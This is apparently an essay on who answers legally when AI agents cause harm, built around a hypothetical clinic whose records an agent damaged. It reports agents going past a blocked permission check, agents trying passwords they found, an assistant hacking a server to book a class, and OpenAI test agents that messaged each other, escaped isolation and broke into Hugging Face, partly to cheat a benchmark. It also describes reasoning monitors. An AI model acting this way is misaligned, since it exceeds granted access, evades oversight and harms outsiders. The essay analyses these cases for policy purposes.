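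Records from other owners can also mislead. In 1,908 trials, Liu gave one leading AI model 53 questions along with wrong answers from another source. The model adopted the wrong answer 54.2% of the time when it saw that answer first and couldn't check the facts, compared with 4.2% when it could check fully. The rate was 31.6% when it had to commit to its own answer before seeing the wrong one. Liu calls these results exploratory because one of the experiment's checks on the model's tool use failed. But they fit with the false cancellations in Chugh and colleagues' tests, where agents also accepted claims they hadn't verified.

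Liu uses a working version every day with dozens of agents, but it covers only the part that applies within one person's system, and the treaties between owners have been designed but not built.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Agents could also make binding agreements without a legislature. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., July 2026) tested this with a board game. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Stepping onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

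The researchers ran six language models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On 20 boards neither player needed help, on 20 both did, and on 40 only Blue did. In one version of the game, the players could promise to pay for each other's later steps and then break the promise, so a player who helped first might get nothing back.

To solve this problem, the researchers let the players negotiate a contract before the game, in up to eight turns. They tried three kinds:

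- The contract lists squares that one player will pay for, and software transfers the chips automatically. A player who has promised a chip and doesn't have it scores zero.
- The contract is the conversation itself. Another language model reads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- The players promise each other part of their points for reaching the goal.

The benefit of sharing points is clearest when only Blue needs a chip. Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points. Red would lose 5 points by giving Blue a chip, so a selfish Red refuses, and Blue scores nothing. If Blue promises 10 points in return, Red ends up with 75 and Blue with 65.

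Wyse and colleagues found that agents did poorly on the boards where only one player needed help, and that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Much of this improvement came from enforcement. When a contract covered a step, software transferred the chip, and the player who had promised it could not refuse. The agents showed they could write agreements worth enforcing, but not that they would keep them without enforcement. The game also has no outsiders, whereas a contract between Ben's agent and firm C's could serve them both well and still harm Dana.

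*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, January 2026) has a narrower aim: limiting the resources an agent uses. Ye and Tan mention a team that left four agents running on a research job. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. An Agent Contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, a time limit, conditions for success and conditions for stopping. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than its own, a rule much like Pidlisnyi's spending limits.

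In Ye and Tan's tests, these contracts cut the text that models processed in repetitive work by 90%, and no agent handed out more than its budget. The list of permitted skills would be the important part for Dana if firm C had left logging in to outside systems off it. Ye and Tan think it makes no sense to penalise an agent that exists for only one task, so their software stops the agent instead.

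### Who would pay Dana

The designs give different answers when applied to the clinic, assuming that somebody discovers what C's agent did.

| Design | Who is penalised | Where the money goes | What Dana gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan's framework | Ben, then firm C | To whoever delegated the work | No claim on these deposits, since she is outside the chain |
| Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity | Firm C | Half to a treasury, half to an insurance pool | Nothing, because the pool pays honest agents in the system |
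| Liu's framework | Nobody, unless existing law says so | There is no fund | Perhaps evidence for a legal claim |
| Ye and Tan's contracts | Nobody, though the agent may stop | There is no fund | Nothing |

AgentCity has the only general compensation fund in the table, and it would be too small even if Dana could claim from it. Suppose the job is worth £1,000, the amount Ana earns from it. Under Ruan and Zhang's formula, firm C would deposit £3,760 and forfeit about £1,240, half of which would go into the fund. The fund also collects 1% of the price of each task. Without any forfeited deposits, it would collect Dana's £30,000 only after £3 million of paid work.

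These sums are small because the formula is based on what a cheater could gain, and C's agent caused far more damage than anyone gained. For firm C to forfeit £30,000, it would have to deposit about £91,000 for an £80 job. At 10% interest this would cost it about £25 a day, which is expensive but not impossible. The bigger problem is that nobody would have known to ask for such a deposit, since tidying addresses doesn't look like a job that could cost a clinic £30,000.

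The judges' deposits have the same weakness. Ruan and Zhang suggest that seven judges each deposit a seventh of the job's value, so bribing five of them would cost at least £714. If the judges could order firm C to pay Dana £30,000, bribing them could be much cheaper for the firm.

Deposits also can't deter something that nobody detects. AgentCity mostly checks the finished work, and the address list may be perfect even if the agent broke rules to get it. A monitoring program freezes any agent that uses its tools more than 40 times on one task or behaves very differently from usual. That might catch an agent that guesses hundreds of passwords, but it could miss C's agent, which had already found one that worked.

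Supporters of shared institutions can reply that preventing harm matters more than paying for it afterwards. The threat of a permanent ban may worry firm C more than losing £1,240. Ruan and Zhang also cite good evidence that groups can govern themselves, from experiments by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues in which people shared a limited resource. Groups that couldn't talk achieved 37% of the possible gains, while groups that talked repeatedly and set their own penalties achieved 97% to 100%. But those groups made rules about a resource they all used. The members of an agent network would make rules that also affect Dana, who has no vote, and they have little reason to spend their deposits on her.

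A human judge already has to approve every claim on AgentCity's pool, and the rules could let outsiders claim too. That would solve the membership problem but not the size problem.

Ordinary insurance could cover larger losses, because insurers spread them over many customers and don't need each customer to lock up the full amount in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that companies could buy policies worth billions for AI agents by 2030 if insurers work together, and warns that shared points of failure could cause very large losses and make cover more expensive. A liability insurer normally pays only when its customer is legally responsible, so Dana would first have to show that firm C, Ben or somebody else owes her the £30,000.

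## The view that whoever runs an agent answers for it

On the simplest view, an agent is a tool, and the person who uses a tool is responsible for what it does. If so, Dana may not need a treaty or an insurance pool to know whom to sue. Ordinary law already treats vending machines and trading programs this way, so the view's supporters see no need for a new social contract.

The view has several arguments in its favor. Almost every agent has an operator, so an injured person nearly always has someone to claim against and doesn't have to work out which company trained the model. The operator decides whether to use an agent, what jobs it gets and which accounts it can reach, and usually earns something from its work. If the fault lay in the model, the operator can try to recover the money from its supplier, with which it has a contract. It may not succeed, because suppliers are likely to write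 contracts that disclaim liability or cap what they pay, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' briefings.

### Rules for electronic agents

US law settled part of the question long before language models. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without human review. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew the terms. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when stock runs low and the supplier's computer confirms the order. The carmaker must pay for the parts because a program is its user's tool and has "no independent volition of its own."

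The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents, which it defines much as the state Act does, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Other law determines when that is so. The drafters of the state Act were a little more specific, and wanted courts to attribute a machine's messages to "the person operating or programing the machine." In 1999 the operator and the programmer were often the same company. Ana operates her agent, but firms A and B programmed it.

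The drafters also assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. But they recognized that AI might one day learn from experience and devise its own instructions, and they left courts free to reinterpret the definition if that happened.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in 2024, is a newer set of rules written with AI in mind. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if that person didn't know about each step or expect the result. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade.

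An optional article makes an exception to this. Suppose Ana's agent misreads a price list and offers Ben £20,000 for the £200 job. The offer is Ana's, but Ben can't hold her to it if she could not reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

The Model Law applies only in countries that enact it, and only to the making and performance of contracts. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability, so a court could find that an action was Ana's and still need other law to decide what she owes. In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted contract rules for consumers' digital assistants. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for businesses, which the institute hasn't yet approved.

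Dana has no contract with anyone in the chain, so she needs a more general rule. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, comes closest to providing one. According to one of its comments, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, that person faces the same consequences as with any other instrument.

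This helps Dana less than it seems to. If a carpenter's hammer breaks and a piece hits a passer-by, the carpenter usually pays only if he was careless, for example because he had noticed the crack and kept using the hammer. Calling an agent a tool therefore doesn't automatically make firm C pay for whatever its agent breaks, even though it does make Ana pay for whatever her agent buys.

### Three disputes

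The best-known chatbot case fits the operator view well. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts how Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022. The chatbot wrongly told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. He took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. In 2024 the tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay.

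The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt therefore did not establish that operators are liable even if they take reasonable care. The case was also an easy one, since the airline ran the chatbot on its own site to answer its own customers.

Singapore's Court of Appeal had a harder case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that ran without supervision. In 2017 a maintenance error at Quoine cut the exchange's own pricing program off from outside market data, and soon few offers were left on the exchange. For this situation, B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, which was 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's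 system then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at B2C2's price.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the law of mistake, a contract can be void if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore asked what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program. He had set the fallback price as a precaution and had not meant to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood and Quoine had breached the contract.

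Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Mance did not think B2C2 should keep the money just because it had left its trading to a computer.

The majority's test works for a program with fixed rules, because the programmer's choices settle what it will do, but it works badly for an agent built on a language model. If Ben's agent accepts Ana's mistaken £20,000 offer while he is asleep, nobody at the company that built the agent decided to accept such an offer, so a court may find no relevant thought. Mance's question, which resembles the Model Law's question about what Ben should have known, would still have a clear answer.

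The third dispute was about who enters a website when an agent visits it. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer, but according to The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity chose not to include a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

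Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a judge barred the assistant from the site the following March. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court let Facebook shut out another company even though users had willingly given that company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the 2016 case.

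On 4 August 2026 the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban. The judges decided that Perplexity had probably never accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser did the communicating and Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's. They did not rule that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the law applies to "whoever" gains access without permission, and that the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person." That left the user as the one gaining access. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, but the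 lawsuit continues.

The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right. The ruling is good for Perplexity but may not be for its users. The court noted that Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service, so a customer who sends an agent anyway could be breaking her contract. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including for negligence. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, thinks courts may start to treat a software company as the one acting if it does enough of the work, though nobody knows how much is enough.

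Firm C probably couldn't use Perplexity's argument, because firm C's agent logged in to the clinic's system, most likely from the firm's own machines. But the hacking law covers only intentional access, and nobody at firm C intended to enter it. Dana would do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

### Owned and ownerless agents

California has made such claims a little easier. Under its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both creators and operators. If Ana's agent had done the damage, firm A, firm B and Ana would all have lost that defense, but the law would not have made any of them responsible. Each could still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

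The Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain take a position on who is responsible, at least for agents that have an owner. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their "canine agentic framework", which they took from medieval English law on animals. It sorts AI systems by how risky they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

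| Animal | Risk | Accountable owner | Example | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told employers they could take a share of workers' tips | The company or agency behind it |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps rank patients in an emergency room | The hospital or manufacturer, under closer regulation |
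| Fox | Low | No | An open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | Often nobody, unless a creator was malicious or extremely careless |
| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money and create more agents without human control | Possibly nobody under existing law |

For Pomeranians and pit bulls, this is the operator view with more regulation for the dangerous cases. The operator view doesn't help with wolves, which the three researchers want governments to keep away from anything dangerous. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, which would serve some of the same purposes as Pidlisnyi's passports and principal bindings. If nobody can trace an agent to a human, he would hold the agent itself liable, as the law does with corporations. An agent may have no money, so he also suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government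 compensation funds.

The categories are harder to apply than they look. Judged by its job, an agent that tidies addresses for £80 is a Pomeranian, and firm C's agent became dangerous only because it happened to find a password. Risk depends on what an agent can reach as well as on what its owner wants done. Ownership can also be unclear, but everyone knew whose agents were involved in the magazine's example of a wolf-like event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. The break-in surprised their creators, but it looks more like a pit bull getting out of the yard, and the usual rule for pit bulls could cover it.

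### When the tool doesn't do as it is told

The operator view is least convincing when the operator is a private person. The Business Times describes an example from IMDA's paper in which a woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The agent can't reach her data because the server is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. According to its reasoning log, it would normally have checked with her, but it assumed that she was asleep and that the class might fill up. Holding her responsible as the user of a tool would make her responsible for a cyberattack when all she wanted was a place in a class. She chose to use the agent, but she could not have foreseen this and had no practical way to inspect or change the software.

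Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that agency law can't fill the gap. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees, assumes a principal who gives the instructions and an agent who agrees to follow them. But an AI agent's suppliers also shape what it does, and the user can't see most of their influence and often has no contract with them.

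A human agent also owes the principal certain duties, and Cheong and colleagues think software can't fulfil four of them:

- **Loyalty** means acting only for the principal, but suppliers can build their own interests into an agent, and an outsider can sometimes redirect it with a hidden instruction.
- **Disclosure** means telling the principal what she would want to know. An agent often can't predict even its own costs, and one study found that the computing used on the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs.
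- **Care** means working as competently as a reasonable person in that job. There is no settled standard for a reasonable AI agent.
- **Obedience** means following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones, and agents fail at both.

The threat of being sued makes human agents take these duties seriously, but software has no savings or reputation to lose. Cheong and colleagues also doubt that courts can treat an agent like an employee, whose employer must pay for harm the employee does on the job. Courts decide what counts as "on the job" partly by asking whether the employee was pursuing personal ends, which an AI agent doesn't have.

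Someone who holds the operator view can accept nearly all of this. The Restatement doesn't treat programs as legal agents either, so an agent's lack of loyalty is no obstacle to treating it as a tool. The comparison with employees may even help the operator view. If an agent never runs private errands, then arguably everything it does is on the job, and its operator should always pay. That rule would be new and much stricter than the one the law applies to tools, but it would not be confusing.

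The argument about control is harder to answer. Cheong and colleagues show that people other than an agent's operator hold much of the control over it, which brings back Matthias's worry about responsibility without control. The reply to Matthias, that somebody chose to put the machine to work, is fair when the operator is a business. Firm C sells an agent's work, so it can decide what the agent can access, test it and buy insurance. The woman who wanted a place in a class can do little except stop using the product. Cheong and colleagues think liability should rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk, and for a personal assistant that is rarely the user.

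### Ana, Ben or firm C

Under the operator view, Ana clearly owes Ben £200 and Ben owes firm C £80, although no human approved either deal.

Under this view, Dana would seek the £30,000 from firm C, because it ran the agent that entered the clinic. She would have to show that the firm was careless. She has a good argument, because the firm let its agent keep going after a permission check had blocked it and did not stop it from trying passwords it found. Firm C could reply that it had never seen its agent do this. In California, it could not use the defense that the agent acted on its own.

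Ben and Ana are in a better position. A person who hires an independent business usually doesn't have to pay for that business's carelessness unless she chose it badly or the work was unusually dangerous. Ben's agent chose firm C, so a court might ask whether Ben let it hire anyone who offered a low price. Ana is one step further removed. She is responsible for Eli as her employee, but he only asked for tidy records.

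Dana might try two other arguments against Ana. One is *ratification*, the rule that someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act can become responsible for it. This argument fails as long as Ana doesn't know how the job got done. The other is that Ana gained the most, since she kept £800 and firm C received £80. UNCITRAL lists benefit as a factor, but it also lists deployment and control, which both favour holding firm C responsible, and the list applies only to contracts.

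If firm C took reasonable care, Dana probably gets nothing from anyone who ran an agent. A legislature could change this by imposing strict liability on business operators. The Business Times warns that such a rule would remove the incentive to test agents, because a careful company would pay as much as a careless one. They would pay the same for any single accident, but the careful company would have fewer accidents. Suppose that, without proper testing, one job in 100 causes £30,000 of damage. That averages £300 a job, so firm C would lose money selling the service for £80. If testing reduces the rate to one job in 10,000, the average falls to £3, which firm C could add to its price.

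## The view that the companies that create agents should answer for them

Firm C can test the agent it runs and restrict what it can access, but only the companies that trained the model and built the agent can change how the model responds when a permission check blocks it. Many people therefore want those companies to pay when an agent causes harm, as a carmaker does when the brakes on its cars fail.

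Creators also know more about an agent's faults, because they run tests that customers never see and hear about failures from all of their customers. They can usually pay, too. A large developer can insure itself and spread the cost over millions of users, while firm C, which charges £80 a job, might go bankrupt over Dana's £30,000.

### Placing the loss where prevention is cheapest

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this argument its best-known economic form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, which gives that party a reason to prevent it.

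Suppose 2,000 businesses use the same agent. Twenty times a year, a copy gets around a block and causes £30,000 of damage, for a yearly total of £600,000. The businesses could prevent this if each paid a technician £200 to set stricter limits, which would cost £400,000 altogether. The company that built the agent could fix it once for £50,000.

If the builder has to pay for the accidents, it will make the change, because doing so saves it £550,000 in the first year. If the operators have to pay, each faces an average loss of £300 a year. The technician would be worth £200 to them, but many won't know the problem exists, and no single business would spend £50,000 on a fix to avoid a £300 loss.

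The same reasoning sometimes places responsibility on someone other than the creator. In Dana's case, firm C was the cheapest avoider if it could have cut its agent off from other companies' systems by changing one setting. Calabresi's principle supports making creators pay mainly for faults that come with every copy of an agent.

### Agents as products

Product liability is the branch of law closest to this idea. US courts recognise three kinds of defect. A product may differ from its design, like a cracked bottle. The design itself may be unsafe, which a claimant often proves by describing a safer one that the maker could reasonably have used. Or the maker may have given inadequate warnings. The maker of a cracked bottle has to pay however careful it was, while claims about design and warnings usually depend on whether the maker's choices were reasonable. A bystander can sue as well as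 a buyer, which matters to Dana.

Manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle, have no close equivalent in AI agents, since every copy of an agent's software is the same. The useful question is about design, for example whether a reasonable builder would have made the agent stop and ask a person when a permission check blocked it.

A claimant first has to persuade the court that software is a product. The main US ruling on an AI app came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to Character Technologies' AI companion for months. According to a column in Observer, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed seven months later. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not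 for claims about the content it produced. She also found that the defendants owed users a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a danger they could foresee and reduce. Google didn't run the chatbot, but the mother alleged that it had contributed technology, and the judge let those claims proceed too.

This was an early ruling that the case could continue, and nobody proved that the app was defective. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case set no precedent. Courts still disagree about whether software platforms are products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't one. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this argument in October when it asked a federal court to dismiss lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting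 Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them.

Conway's distinction between design and content may help people harmed by agents. An agent that logs in to a clinic's computer isn't expressing anything, whereas a chatbot's answers are clearly content.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a creator losing control of its agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated computers without internet access, but the agents could get software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet.

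Agents had already misused this service while OpenAI was training new models in May and June. They left each other messages in it and used a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but the managers in charge did not know what the messages meant, and within days the agents were doing both again. Agents that were stuck on their tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 12 July, they used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws to take control of Hugging Face servers, where they obtained some private data.

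Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer but carried on because the published version of the test also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement two days later.

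This case is unusually simple because OpenAI trained the models, built the agents, set the task and ran everything on its own machines, so no customer or outside owner could share the blame. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's account contains plenty of evidence that a creator can influence such behaviour. Cheating became more common during one of the training runs, and OpenAI thinks that run may have reinforced it. When OpenAI later tested the models with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

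OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it didn't use them on this test. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had already improved the monitors using what it learned from its investigation. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left some protections off to measure the most the models could do.

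The OpenAI case can't show that the creator view is better than the operator view, because OpenAI was both creator and operator. The hundredfold drop also came from the instructions and software around the model. In Ana's case firm B would choose those, so the drop is better evidence for making firm B answer than for making firm A answer. Product liability doesn't fit the OpenAI case well either, since it mostly covers things that companies sell or supply, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

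### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face said that it would not sue, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under a state hacking law that covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also cites AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

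AB 316 removes a defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. Some OpenAI staff noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet, but by the company's account nobody there linked its agents to the incident at Hugging Face until 20 July. LASST also has to show that the incident injured it, although nobody hacked its computers. It claims that its staff had to put aside dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public. It is asking for its legal fees and for court orders, including one that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and was still fighting it in early November, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's survey *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

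Florida's suit is older and mostly concerns ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The claims include negligence, strict liability for defective design and failure to warn (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

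On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, cited the Hugging Face break-in when he asked for a temporary ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied by pointing to its pause in training its most capable models. Florida was still seeking the ban in early November, when Dickinson Wright published its survey.

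California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He has the strongest case of the three on paper, because he doesn't need to prove that OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. He accuses the company of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 separate cyberattacks.

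Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch, while OpenAI says it learned of it from its own alert on 19 July. The state wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). By mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

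None of the three suits would compensate Hugging Face directly, let alone somebody in Dana's position.

### Law in force and law proposed

Congress hasn't passed a law on liability for AI agents. The table compares two laws that already exist with two bills.

| Rule | Status | Who may have to pay | What triggers liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody automatically | Nothing by itself, but developers, modifiers and users lose the "AI did it" defence |
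| EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted in 2024, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software developers | A defect that causes harm, with no need to prove carelessness |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in the US Senate since September 2025 | Mainly developers | Harm from a defective AI system, which the bill would classify as a product |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill announced on 1 October 2026 | Operators and developers | Hacking by an agent, with a separate test for each |

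The EU directive includes software in its definition of a product, which settles the dispute in *Garcia* for Europe. If a case is too technical for the claimant to prove a defect without excessive difficulty, a court may presume one, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But only individuals can claim, and the directive covers corrupted data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, so it doesn't cover Dana's clinic records. A patient whom the clinic harmed because of the corrupted records might have a claim.

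Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act to address incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Under the bill, according to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenders.

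The developer's test avoids the main weakness in LASST's case because nobody would have to prove that the company knew about a particular break-in. After July 2026, any large developer has reason to know that its agents may be able to hack, so most disputes would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone whose agent pays the wrong supplier or books the wrong operation.

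Hawley wants to go further, and argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, Krishnan (2026) contrasts this with the White House's preference for voluntary, "morally binding" commitments. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

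### Objections

Speakers at a congressional panel in October 2026 raised many of the objections. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that they thought liability would be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, when several people have modified an openly released model, or when nobody intended the harm.

**Creators can't foresee every use.** Product liability has never required a manufacturer to predict particular accidents. A ladder maker doesn't know who will fall or where, but it knows that people lean ladders against uneven walls. Similarly, Firm A may have thousands of business customers and know little about what any of them does, and it could not have predicted that an agent tidying addresses would damage a clinic. But OpenAI blames its agents' behaviour partly on cheating and on persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, and it is now training models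 to stay within their permissions even when they find exposed credentials. C's agent did almost exactly what that training is supposed to prevent, so a developer could not easily call it a surprise now.

This reply doesn't cover deliberate misuse. If firm C had told its agent to break into the clinic, firm C should bear most of the responsibility. The creator might still share responsibility if it had left out an ordinary safeguard, much as a company that sells a safe with a useless lock shares responsibility for a theft.

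**Openly released models have no single controller.** When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't monitor, correct or recall the copies. Others may remove the model's safeguards within days. The developer still controls what it trains the model to do and whether to release it, so it could reasonably answer for faults it could have found before release.

The EU directive sensibly treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, so firm B would answer for a free model it chose to build on. The weakness of holding the last company to modify a model liable is that it may be too small to compensate a victim.

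**Heavy liability may deter useful work.** Suppose firm A earns 50p from each job that an agent does with its model, and one job in 10,000 causes £30,000 of damage. If firm A has to pay for all the damage, it will pay £3 a job on average and have to charge £3.50 to keep earning 50p. Ana would hardly notice, since the agent's job earns her £1,000. A customer who gains only £2 from a job would stop using the agent, but that is the right result if the job causes £3 of harm on average.

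Creator liability works less well if customers can switch to a free model whose makers have no money, because the harm then continues without anyone paying for it. Developers also can't charge for all the good their models do. If an agent finds a dangerous bug in free software, millions of strangers benefit and the developer gets nothing from them, but it would have to pay any strangers the agent harmed. Strict liability for every loss could therefore discourage some work that is worth doing. Holding creators liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions reduces this risk but leaves more victims without compensation.

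Insurance may not solve the problem. The panel discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, which set up an insurance and liability system for the US nuclear industry. Panel members doubted that insurers could price AI risks well, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

The objection that liability would deter useful work is hard to apply to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI already had monitors that could have warned it, but did not connect them to the test. Connecting them would have cost far less than the investigation, security work and research delays that followed. If the prospect of paying for damage had persuaded the company to connect them, no useful work would have been lost.

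### Firms A and B

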